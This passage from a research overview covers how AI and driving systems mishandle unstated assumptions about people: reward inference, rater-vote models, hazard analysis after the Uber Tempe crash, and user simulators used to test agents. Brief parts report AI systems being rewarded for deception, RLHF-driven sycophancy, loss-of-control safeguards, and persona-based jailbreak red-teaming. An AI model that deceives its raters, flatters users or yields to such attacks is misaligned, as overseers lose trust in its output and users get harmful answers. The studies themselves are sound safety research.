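where D measures how far the assumed model is from the person's real behavior, in the situations she actually encounters, and c is a positive constant. The squared error can therefore grow only in proportion to D, and a better model gives a better guarantee. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more valuable never makes people turn away from it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, must not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. This sounds harmless, but the researchers found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

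They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, and there was no sign that a small remaining error could make the estimate badly wrong.

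Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of numerical distance to compare reward functions, because two functions can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, they prove that assuming noisy rationality doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, however small the error in the model of behavior.

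One of their results concerns the discount rate γ, a number below 1 that states how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. A program can't distinguish a reward R from

R + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and Φ assigns any number to each situation. A person gains a bonus on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving, so the additions cancel and her behavior stays the same. But they cancel only if she really discounts at γ. If her true rate is γ*, each arrival leaves behind

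(γ − γ*) · Φ(s′)

Suppose the program assumes a discount rate of 0.99, her true rate is 0.98, and Φ is 1,000 in some situation. The leftover is 10, which is much larger than real rewards of around 1. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount rate removes the guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a program whose model of how actions change the world is slightly wrong.

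These theorems are compatible with the encouraging tests. In Lunar Lander, the program had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, so it could not infer huge hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate say that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those that remain. Reward inference is probably safer for narrow questions, such as where someone is trying to land, than for learning everything a person values.

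### Choosing how rational people are

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong value of β in a noisy rationality model does no harm if the program has observed the person's behavior completely, because the error stretches or shrinks all the inferred values together and leaves their order unchanged. By contrast, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that no error is harmless in a model that assumes people always choose perfectly.

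With only a few observations, β matters more. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating people's rationality does more damage than underestimating it. If a person picks an option worth d less than the best one, noisy rationality gives that choice a probability of at most

exp(−β · d)

For d = 2, this is about 14 percent when β = 1, but less than 0.005 percent when β = 5. A program that sets β too high may therefore rule out someone's true preferences because of one slip. If it sets β too low, it stays uncertain longer than necessary.

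Many earlier programs used β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β by asking people to pursue goals already given to the program. In their simulations, four such goals with five responses each were enough for a good estimate. Estimating β improved the inferred preferences even when people had systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real people. The most informative type of feedback also depended on β: comparisons when people made many mistakes, and demonstrations when they made few.

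Fitting β would not correct the program that watched the traveler. It would still infer that she prefers A, by 1.39/β, which is positive for every positive β. A lower β makes the program less confident in this mistaken conclusion, but only information about when she knew that B was open can reverse it.

### Can programs learn people's biases?

A program could instead try to learn people's biases along with their preferences. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues did this for specific biases such as short-sighted planning. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues inferred people's rewards more accurately by also learning their mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Both teams decided in advance what kind of bias to look for.

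Learning biases of an unknown kind is much harder. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried it in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of their neural networks. Better networks might help, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to any method that uses behavior alone. A practical approach is to ask people which biases are likely and then estimate the strength of each from data, since Chan and colleagues found that the right type of bias often matters more than its exact strength.

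### Wrong models in chatbot training

Chatbot training relies on the choices of raters who compare answers. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish between two reasons why raters might split evenly. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. If one of two fluent medical answers contains a subtle dosing error, most raters may miss it and choose at random. The model then infers that the answers are equally good.

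Xing's alternative describes each comparison by

log odds = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful rater would find. Here β measures how much of that difference raters notice in this particular comparison, and η is any tilt toward one answer for another reason, such as its format. If β were the same everywhere, it would only rescale the scores. When it varies, the scores can rank answers in the wrong order even though most raters choose correctly every time.

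Suppose careful raters would score answers A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

A wins both of its comparisons. But if each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's large margin over C lifts it above A, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer B, the second-best answer.

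More votes of the same kind would not correct this, because the scores already fit the votes as well as any scores can. Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate quality, attention and tilt, which is much the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Even when developers know how much attention raters pay, they need more votes when attention is low. If raters notice a tenth as much of a small difference, developers need about a hundred times as many votes to find out which answer is better.

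To look for the problem in real data, Xing analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. If a single score for each model explains the votes, the gaps between scores should add up. For example, if model A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the votes did not fit this pattern, compared with an average of 2.5 percent from chance alone. The difference is unlikely to be an accident, but it is small, and single scores still describe the votes well. Inattention may not be the cause, since mixing different questions and voters can have the same effect.

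A good fit isn't much reassurance that the scores measure quality. If raters consistently favor a familiar format, the gaps between answers are still consistent with each other, so the scores fit perfectly while counting format as quality.

Disagreement between raters also causes problems. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify groups with different preferences from comparisons of two answers, and need rankings of at least three. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT, constructs a case with four answers in which people lean toward one pair but the fitted scores favor the other pair on average. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that any departure from the Bradley–Terry model can sharply increase the number of comparisons needed, but says this doesn't make training on comparisons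 useless. These results don't establish how often such problems occur in commercial chatbots.

Collecting more votes is therefore a poor way to correct for differences that raters can't detect. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) had shown that raters who observe only part of what an AI system did can reward deceptive behavior because they falsely believe the result is better. Giving raters more time, more information or help from another AI system would address the cause more directly, though Xing leaves measuring the effect of each to future experiments.

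### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

A language model can predict people's behavior without a formula for it, but its training can still give it a wrong picture of people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and an even chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5.

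The researchers used 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of their choices correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

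Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer what someone wanted from a choice she had made. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The error is hard to catch because a reviewer who would make the same mistake may find a model's explanation of someone's behavior convincing. A language model that plays the user in a test could likewise seem realistic while behaving more rationally than real users do.

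These models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. More recent studies mostly examine the choices models make themselves. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. Most of the models outperformed people and came close to the best possible results, but they used different strategies from people. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that as models became more advanced, their answers to questions of preference became more like people's, but advanced models often gave rational answers to questions of belief.

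Neither study establishes what the models predict people will do. A model that chooses rationally can still accurately predict that a person won't, just as an economist can. Training on people's real choices may be one remedy. Liu and colleagues report that when Binz and Schulz trained a language model on the same collection of gambles, it predicted people's choices about as well as models built for the task.

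## How can unstated assumptions be found in a design?

Developers can't correct a false assumption about people until someone notices that the system depends on it. Engineers can start looking for such assumptions before the system runs by comparing the project's documents, code, training manuals and trouble reports, which often contradict one another.

### Hidden from whom?

Harel and colleagues define a hidden assumption as a property or behavior of a system that would belong in a requirements document and that affects how people develop, test or use the system. Nobody follows it up fully, because the people it affects don't know about it. They distinguish three grades by who is unaware:

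- Nobody has written the assumption down, but anyone on the project could describe it correctly if asked.
- The assumption is in the code or a document, but some people who should know about it, such as customers, have no access to it.
- Nobody has written it down, and developers, customers and users are all unaware of it despite working together carefully.

Uber's software had an explicit rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks, so someone at the company could once have explained it. If the operators didn't know about the rule, the company could have fixed that by telling them. An assumption that nobody chose is harder to find, such as the simulated braking system's dependence on which direction people cross from.

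Some hidden assumptions are useful. A business program that prints an error message and stops may depend on a person being there to read it, but this takes less work than handling every error automatically. Harel and colleagues therefore suggest weighing the benefit of raising an assumption against the effort of discussing it.

### Questions that the structure suggests

Reviewers tend to overlook what a document leaves out. Harel and colleagues propose going through a design's structure and writing a question for each place where there could be an unstated assumption. The questions in this table come from applying their procedure to the driving cases.

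| Structural sign | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| The design treats all members of a class alike | How do children differ from adults, and should the car respond differently? |
| The design assumes that two sets don't overlap | Can someone be both a pedestrian and part of a moving bicycle? |
| The design treats a change as instantaneous | What does the software predict while a cyclist is getting off? |
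| One rule covers every case within a category | Is pulling over safe after every side collision? |
| The list of cases looks complete | What can a pedestrian do that isn't on the list of goals? |

If a program checks a condition in one place but not in another, a reader can't tell whether the programmer thought the condition was always true in the second place, thought it was irrelevant there or forgot to check it. A programmer who uses a fixed number, such as a walking speed, assumes something about the value and, less obviously, that the same value suits everybody.

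The number of questions grows quickly. A list of n object types has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, so the 23 classes in nuScenes give 253 pairs to check for overlap, and more than 8 million possible combinations of classes. Harel and colleagues concede that the procedure may be intractable for large systems, and suggest random sampling or concentrating on suspicious parts.

They also recommend comparing a system's own documents with outside knowledge, including textbooks, regulations, rival products and accounts of famous failures. Comparing two internal documents can be enough. Anyone who compared Uber's list of training scenarios with its software's list of pedestrian goals would have seen the gap.

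Explanations can also reveal unstated assumptions. If an engineer closed a trouble ticket because "everything worked as expected," the expectation may have been wrong. If a company repeatedly has to explain to users what its product can't do, the design probably depends on something those users don't know.

### Can language models do the searching?

Harel and colleagues tried parts of this work with GPT-4 in 2023. The model expanded abbreviated variable names, worked out that a few lines of arithmetic computed a price after discount and tax, and listed what an online store has to handle. When the researchers asked it what was missing from a simple model of a vehicle's states, its ten suggestions included whether the driver was alert, tired, impaired or distracted.

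In the most informative trial, ChatGPT was asked for the assumptions behind the standard formulas for a pendulum. It listed thirteen, including a rigid rod and no friction, but missed that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. It answered correctly when asked about each directly. A model can therefore have the relevant knowledge and still not mention it, which is a good reason to keep a standing list of questions. These demonstrations used small examples, so they can't establish how often a model would find a dangerous assumption in a real design.

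*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) presents a system that picks out ambiguous words in a software requirement, uses a language model to identify the assumptions behind each one, and has a human analyst confirm the answers. The paper reports a test on 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions.

| Method | Share of reported assumptions that matched the reference list | Share of the reference list found |
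|---|---|---|
| Searching for vague keywords | 41% | 53% |
| Language model with a plain prompt | 63% | 61% |
| Full system with step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 78% |

The improvement over a plain prompt is large, but the test is weaker than it looks. Singh and colleagues call the reference list manually annotated, but by their own description a language model wrote the entries, so the scores may partly measure agreement between models. They used Llama 3.3, an older model, so a current one might do better on the same test.

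The system is also aimed mostly at vague wording. It can turn "quickly" into "within 200 milliseconds", and some of its entries concern people, such as the assumption that office staff will use an "easy to use" program. But a requirement such as "the car shall yield to pedestrians at crosswalks" contains no vague words. It is dangerous because of what it omits, and a tool's good score on vague words is little evidence that the tool would detect the omission.

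### From a death back to a belief

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from MIT, starts from the harm instead of the wording. Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified, and it treats people and software as parts of the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps.

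1. Analysts list the losses that anyone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as a death. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Turning a hazard around gives a safety constraint, so "the car comes too close to a person" becomes "the car must keep a safe distance from people".
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. Every controller, human or software, has a process model, meaning the beliefs it uses to choose its commands.
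3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, because it gives it in the wrong situation, because the timing or order is wrong, or because the command stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why a safe command would have no effect. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a false process model. The handbook tells analysts to consider beliefs about the future as well as the present.

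Applied to the Tempe design, the analysis might look like this.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A person dies or is injured |
| Hazard | The car comes too close to a person on the road |
| Control structure | Supervisors direct the operator, the operator oversees the software, and the software steers and brakes |
| Unsafe control action | The software does not brake while a person is crossing into the car's path |
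| Loss scenario | The software predicts that the person won't cross, because a pedestrian away from a crosswalk has no goal of crossing |

The missing goal belongs in step 4. Leveson and Thomas warn against putting a controller's belief into step 3, where analysts should describe the true situation. This helps because the entry "a person is crossing" doesn't depend on what the software can represent. Analysts then have to ask what belief could keep the software from braking. It might classify the person as a bicycle traveling along the lane, or receive the person's past positions correctly and then discard them. These scenarios matter more than the missing goal in Elaine Herzberg's case, because the software never labeled her a pedestrian.

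The diagram alone would have raised doubts about the operator, because she got no signal when the software began its one-second pause and little of the video of operators at work reached their supervisors. STPA also requires analysts to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, so they would have had to list the software's failure even if they assumed the operator would brake.

This analysis benefits from hindsight, because the crash report supplied the right scenario. An analyst in 2017 could have completed the same table with a broken sensor in the last row instead. Uber employed people who knew the software's rules and people who knew how pedestrians cross Mill Avenue, but STPA would have helped them find the missing goal only if they had worked on step 4 together.

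### How much does STPA find?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't heard about, and only STPA found its cause. That is a much fairer test than the Tempe table. But Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and their summary gives no counts of false alarms or missed hazards.

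Google tried STPA on the reliability of its online services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for so little labor, but the estimate is Google's own, and the result concerns service failures, not assumptions about how pedestrians or users behave.

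Building scenarios is the STPA step that matters most for false beliefs, but beginners may get stuck on it. Partly for this reason, and partly so that reviewers can find gaps, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. STPA also requires a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests using language models for the repetitive parts, which could free experts to concentrate on the scenarios. If a model also writes the scenarios, it might leave out irrational behavior, since some models predict that people will act more rationally than they do.

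Researchers have recently applied STPA to AI systems more generally. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still cause a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for keeping an AI under human control. For example, safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities, and if they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

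Step 4 is harder when a system's behavior is learned. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps for systems trained by trial and error, because the steps map clearly onto engineered parts but not onto a trained neural network. For an end-to-end driving model, the scenario "the network has learned that people here don't cross" is therefore a guess until somebody tests it.

The choice of losses also affects who benefits. *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness among the losses that STPA can cover. A team that listed only "injury to a person" could accept a design that is safe on average. If the team also listed "the car protects wheelchair users less well than others", it would have to look for scenarios that affect them.

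### Which assumptions deserve attention?

A common objection to all these methods is that every program rests on countless assumptions. A driving program assumes that pedestrians don't fly, that roads are solid and that people are bigger than cats. A team that tried to list them all would never finish, and the important ones would be hard to find among the rest.

The best approach is to rank the assumptions. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method that the research organization RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Planners pick out assumptions that are both *load-bearing* (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and *vulnerable* (events could plausibly overturn them). The assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow is load-bearing but not vulnerable, so nobody needs to discuss it.

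For each assumption that is both, planners choose a *signpost*, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing. They also prepare a *shaping action* to help keep the assumption true and a *hedging action* in case it fails. Uber assumed that operators watch the road. A rising number of phone violations would have been a signpost, a camera that chimes when the driver looks away is a shaping action, and leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would have been a hedging action.

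Dewar also recommends showing the finished list to outsiders and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. This invites them to add assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. At Uber, an operator who had braked for jaywalkers that week could have added the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks.

The evidence for the method is mostly anecdotal. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers one or two important assumptions that planners hadn't stated. In late 2000, for instance, a manufacturer was planning on the assumption that the economy would keep growing, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative. He acknowledges that it's hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

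Ranking assumptions by vulnerability can mislead, because people can badly misjudge what is likely. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. They were assumed to malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but malfunctioned twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. She proposes asking only whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, then ranking by the severity of the result.

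Her rule prevents a team from dismissing a deadly event with a made-up probability. But almost any assumption about people could fail, and many of the failures could kill someone, so the rule gives about the same priority to a pedestrian who crosses mid-block and one who sprints at Olympic speed. Any ranking covers only the assumptions a team has listed. For those, a reasonable compromise is to record and monitor assumptions based on severity alone, since this takes little effort, and to consider both severity and measured frequency before making an expensive design change.

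### Checking an assumption after launch

Leveson extends Dewar's idea to systems in operation. Her *leading indicators* are warning signs that a safety assumption is false or weakening. Each one includes the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails.

Her main example is TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its documentation states that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt maneuver that defeats the escape. This is an assumption about how other pilots behave, and because it's written down, aviation authorities can reconsider it when drones or new kinds of aircraft enter the airspace.

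Unchecked assumptions contributed to a midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The safety arrangements depended on two air traffic controllers being on duty, on pilots obeying TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, and on airlines training them to do so. The staffing and training problems were both detectable before the collision, since the control center had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for some time and the airline's training had long been wrong. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible hadn't done it.

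Uber did check, but it treated operators' phone violations as individual misconduct. Under Leveson's scheme, the violations would also have been evidence against the design, and the planned response might have been to bring back the second operator.

A planned change can also show where to look for unstated assumptions. If a rule had required Waymo to re-review every feature that uses predictions whenever a software release affected them, the company might have caught its school-bus error before the cars reached a school.

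An indicator needs to be tied to a particular assumption and to a person who has to act on it. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Leveson writes that before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA's Space Shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month, and that none of them helped predict the accident.

### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses hazards that engineers have not yet identified (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and software faults. ISO 21448 covers cars that can be dangerous without any such fault, for example because their specification is incomplete. It calls this an *insufficiency of specification*, and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. In Tempe, the missing goal was an insufficiency of specification, and a pedestrian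 crossing mid-block would have been a triggering condition for it. Uber couldn't have followed the standard because its first version appeared in 2019, after the crash.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers analyze the design for possible triggering conditions, including foreseeable misuse by drivers and other road users, then change the design and test it again. A 2021 draft from ISO includes guidance on using STPA for this analysis. Companies look for scenarios the analysis missed through long road tests, simulations, and continued monitoring of the cars after sale. They aim to show that the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently low", according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*.

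Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much remains unseen, the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers have sorted n encounters into types, the chance that the next one belongs to a new type is about

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types they have seen exactly once. With 10,000 encounters and 20 such types, the chance is about 0.2 percent. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would at first meet about 20 new kinds daily, though most would be harmless.

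The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the software sorts what it detects. If it classifies a woman wheeling a bicycle as just a bicycle, the engineers may never count her as something new. Tests with real or simulated people can supply some of the behavior that a fleet hasn't encountered or its software hasn't recognized.

### What fleet logs can contradict

If a car logs both what it predicted and what happened next, engineers can find a false forecast without waiting for a crash or a near miss. The planner described earlier put the chance of a crossing at 1 in 20,000 when it was really 1 in 2,000. Over 10,000 encounters, that estimate predicts an average of 0.5 crossings, but about five people will cross. If the estimate were right and the encounters were independent, the chance of five or more crossings would be less than 1 in 5,000. If the planner treats crossing as impossible,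 a single crossing proves it wrong.

Uber's cars encountered jaywalkers often enough that this comparison would probably have revealed the problem quickly. Operator takeovers are especially informative because engineers can run the recorded sensor data from each one through the software to see what it would have done if nobody had braked, as Uber did after the crash.

A log can also contain the same mistake as the software that wrote it. Because Uber's system treated Herzberg as a new object whenever her label changed, an automatic search for pedestrians who had crossed the road might have returned nothing, even if the log included her every position. Someone would have had to review the raw recordings or ask the operator.

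Human reports help reveal unstated assumptions because an operator can write "woman pushing a bike across the road" even if the software has no label for that. But they depend on people's willingness to report. A fall in reports can mean that the cars have improved, or that operators are so used to braking for jaywalkers that they no longer mention it. STAMP Workshop's *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators* (2025) proposes tracking how actively staff report safety problems, although its demonstration uses fictitious data.

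## How can red-teaming test for people who behave unexpectedly?

Logs and operators' reports show only what people have already done around a system. *Red-teaming*, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail before it fails in use, can cover behavior that nobody has recorded yet. Testing for people who are confused, hurried, disabled, distressed or breaking a minor rule requires a different approach from the attacks that the term usually brings to mind in AI, such as trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon.

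### Why a system can resist attackers and fail ordinary people

When an attacker asks for something harmful, the safe response is usually to refuse, and developers can train a chatbot to recognize such requests. If a pregnant woman plays down her bleeding, a filter for harmful requests won't catch the problem because she isn't asking for anything harmful, and a refusal would leave her without the advice she needs.

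*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a hearing-health service in South Africa, a diabetes coach for women in Kenya and a screening service for lung patients in India. A language model played the users, and local staff compared its behavior with real conversations. The chatbots recognized emergencies at first, but tended to withdraw their advice when the user played down a symptom without adding any medical information. One user, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less, then remarked that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that a couple of small movements "can be normal". The Kenyan chatbot initially stuck to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios.

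Giving an attacker an ordinary person's background doesn't solve this problem. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas to a program that rewrites harmful requests until a model answers one. Across six models, the program got unsafe answers in 15.3 percent of attempts without personas and 25.7 percent with its most effective expert persona, a "historical revisionist". The rate was 14.3 percent with a stay-at-home mother and 13.3 percent with a yoga instructor. Ordinary personas that the program invented for each request did slightly better than no persona, at 16.0 percent, and produced the most varied prompts.

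The personas' success rates don't show that ordinary users pose little risk, because every prompt started from a collection of harmful requests. The "mother", for example, asked for help arguing that she should keep a gun at home despite legal restrictions. The test didn't cover a tired parent who asks about a dose of medicine and forgets to mention the child's weight.

### Searching for dangerous pedestrians

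Vehicle testers use *adversarial scenario generation*, in which a program varies a simulated pedestrian's path, speed and timing, measures how close the car comes to hitting her, and uses the result to choose the next trial. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving systems, describes a simulated pedestrian that learns by trial and error which direction and speed lead to collisions. Practitioners considered the method useful but weren't using it. If nothing limits what the pedestrian can do, the search may produce one who throws herself at the car, and engineers learn little from a collision that no car could have avoided.

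Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, kept the search plausible by varying who the pedestrian was and when she appeared, while a model of human perception and decision-making controlled how she crossed. The model's developers had compared its behavior with that of real people in a simulator study. The researchers drew 100 simulated people with different characteristics. For each person p, a program looked for the time t that minimized

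PET(p, t), with 6 ≤ t ≤ 18

where t is how many seconds away the car is when the person appears. PET, or post-encroachment time, is the number of seconds between one of them passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The program ran 60 trials per person, and the researchers treated a gap below 1.5 seconds as unsafe.

Only eight of the 100 people produced an unsafe gap, and only in some trials. If 8 percent of pedestrians are like this, a test with five randomly chosen people has a 66 percent chance of including none of them.

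The researchers then adjusted how far from an obstacle the car began an emergency stop, tuning it separately for the eight risky people, for eight chosen at random, and for an older "jaywalker" model that dashes, freezes in the road and retreats. The table shows how each setting performed with the 100 simulated people.

| Pedestrians used for tuning | Shortest gap (seconds) | Trials with abrupt braking | Average delay (seconds) |
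|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 1.05 | 83% | 0.12 |
| Eight risky people | 1.80 | 17% | 0.05 |
| Eight random people | 1.23 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Jaywalker model | 1.62 | 38% | 0.25 |

Tuning on the jaywalker model removed the unsafe gaps but made the car brake too early, which supports the case for realistic pedestrians. But the comparison somewhat favors the risky group because the 100 test cases included the eight the researchers used for tuning. The car also had a very simple controller and met one pedestrian at a time.

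Testers who decide which behavior is plausible are also making an assumption about people. All 100 simulated people waited at the curb and then used a marked crosswalk, so however long the search ran, it could not have produced someone who crossed elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did. Some behavior that looks exaggerated does occur in real life. A tester who ruled out pedestrians who freeze in the road might have excluded the woman in the 2023 Cruise crash, who had stopped in a traffic lane.

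Testers could instead rule out only what is physically impossible. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for computer-generated vehicle maneuvers, using criteria such as limits on acceleration. Most types of maneuver passed about as often as the recorded driving used to train the generator, but the pass rate fell by almost 10 percentage points for a cut-through maneuver that was rare in the training data. If pedestrian generators have the same weakness, they will be least reliable at producing unusual behavior, which is what testers need most from them.

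### Simulated users are too cooperative

For chatbots and agents, the user simulator plays the role of the simulated pedestrian. It is a model of normal behavior, so it can contain the same assumptions as the system it tests.

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, relies on such a simulator. The simulated customer asks to change a flight or return an order, the agent works with the company's database and rules, and a program checks the final state of the database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest.

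The simulators gave more information at once than people did, stayed polite and seldom accused the agent of anything. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short. For people, the figures were 15.3 percent and 29 percent. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

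In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones. They found that people more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulators tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person can backfire. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini, using what they had learned about real users. Its behavior became more human in some ways, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was too small to rule out that better instructions would work.

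τ-bench's automatic check also has problems. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations it failed to be successful, and 33 percent of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check was the same for people and simulators, so the comparison between them is still informative, but neither success rate is a good estimate of how many customers would be satisfied.

### Whom do simulators represent worst?

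*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulators represent some groups better than others. GPT-4o was the agent in every run, and its success rate on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending only on which model played the customer.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in nearly every group, and gave each person four of 18 selected tasks. In earlier trials with simulated customers, the agent's success on these tasks had ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so its simulated average was 50 percent. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success with people and its success with simulated customers at each level of difficulty.

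| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1 percent of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4 percent with AAVE speakers, although the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

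Part of the calibration error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If the simulated trials of a task all failed or all succeeded, the success rate with people can differ in only one direction. But this applies to every group, so it doesn't explain the gap between dialects.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2 percent of the failures with people to the user, but only 40 percent of those with simulated users. An agent that works only when customers state everything precisely depends on the assumption that they will, even if its failures are attributed to them. A company could miss this assumption if it took the figures to mean that its agent works well and its customers are careless.

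### Simulators that break their instructions

A simulator can also fail to play its assigned customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators on 375 tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent depending on the simulator. In 24.4 percent of the agent's successful conversations, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions.

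The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened with a full name and phone number. Such violations lowered the success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, but in successful conversations they saved the agent about one action, such as a database search. An agent that is bad at getting information from a confused customer could therefore score well.

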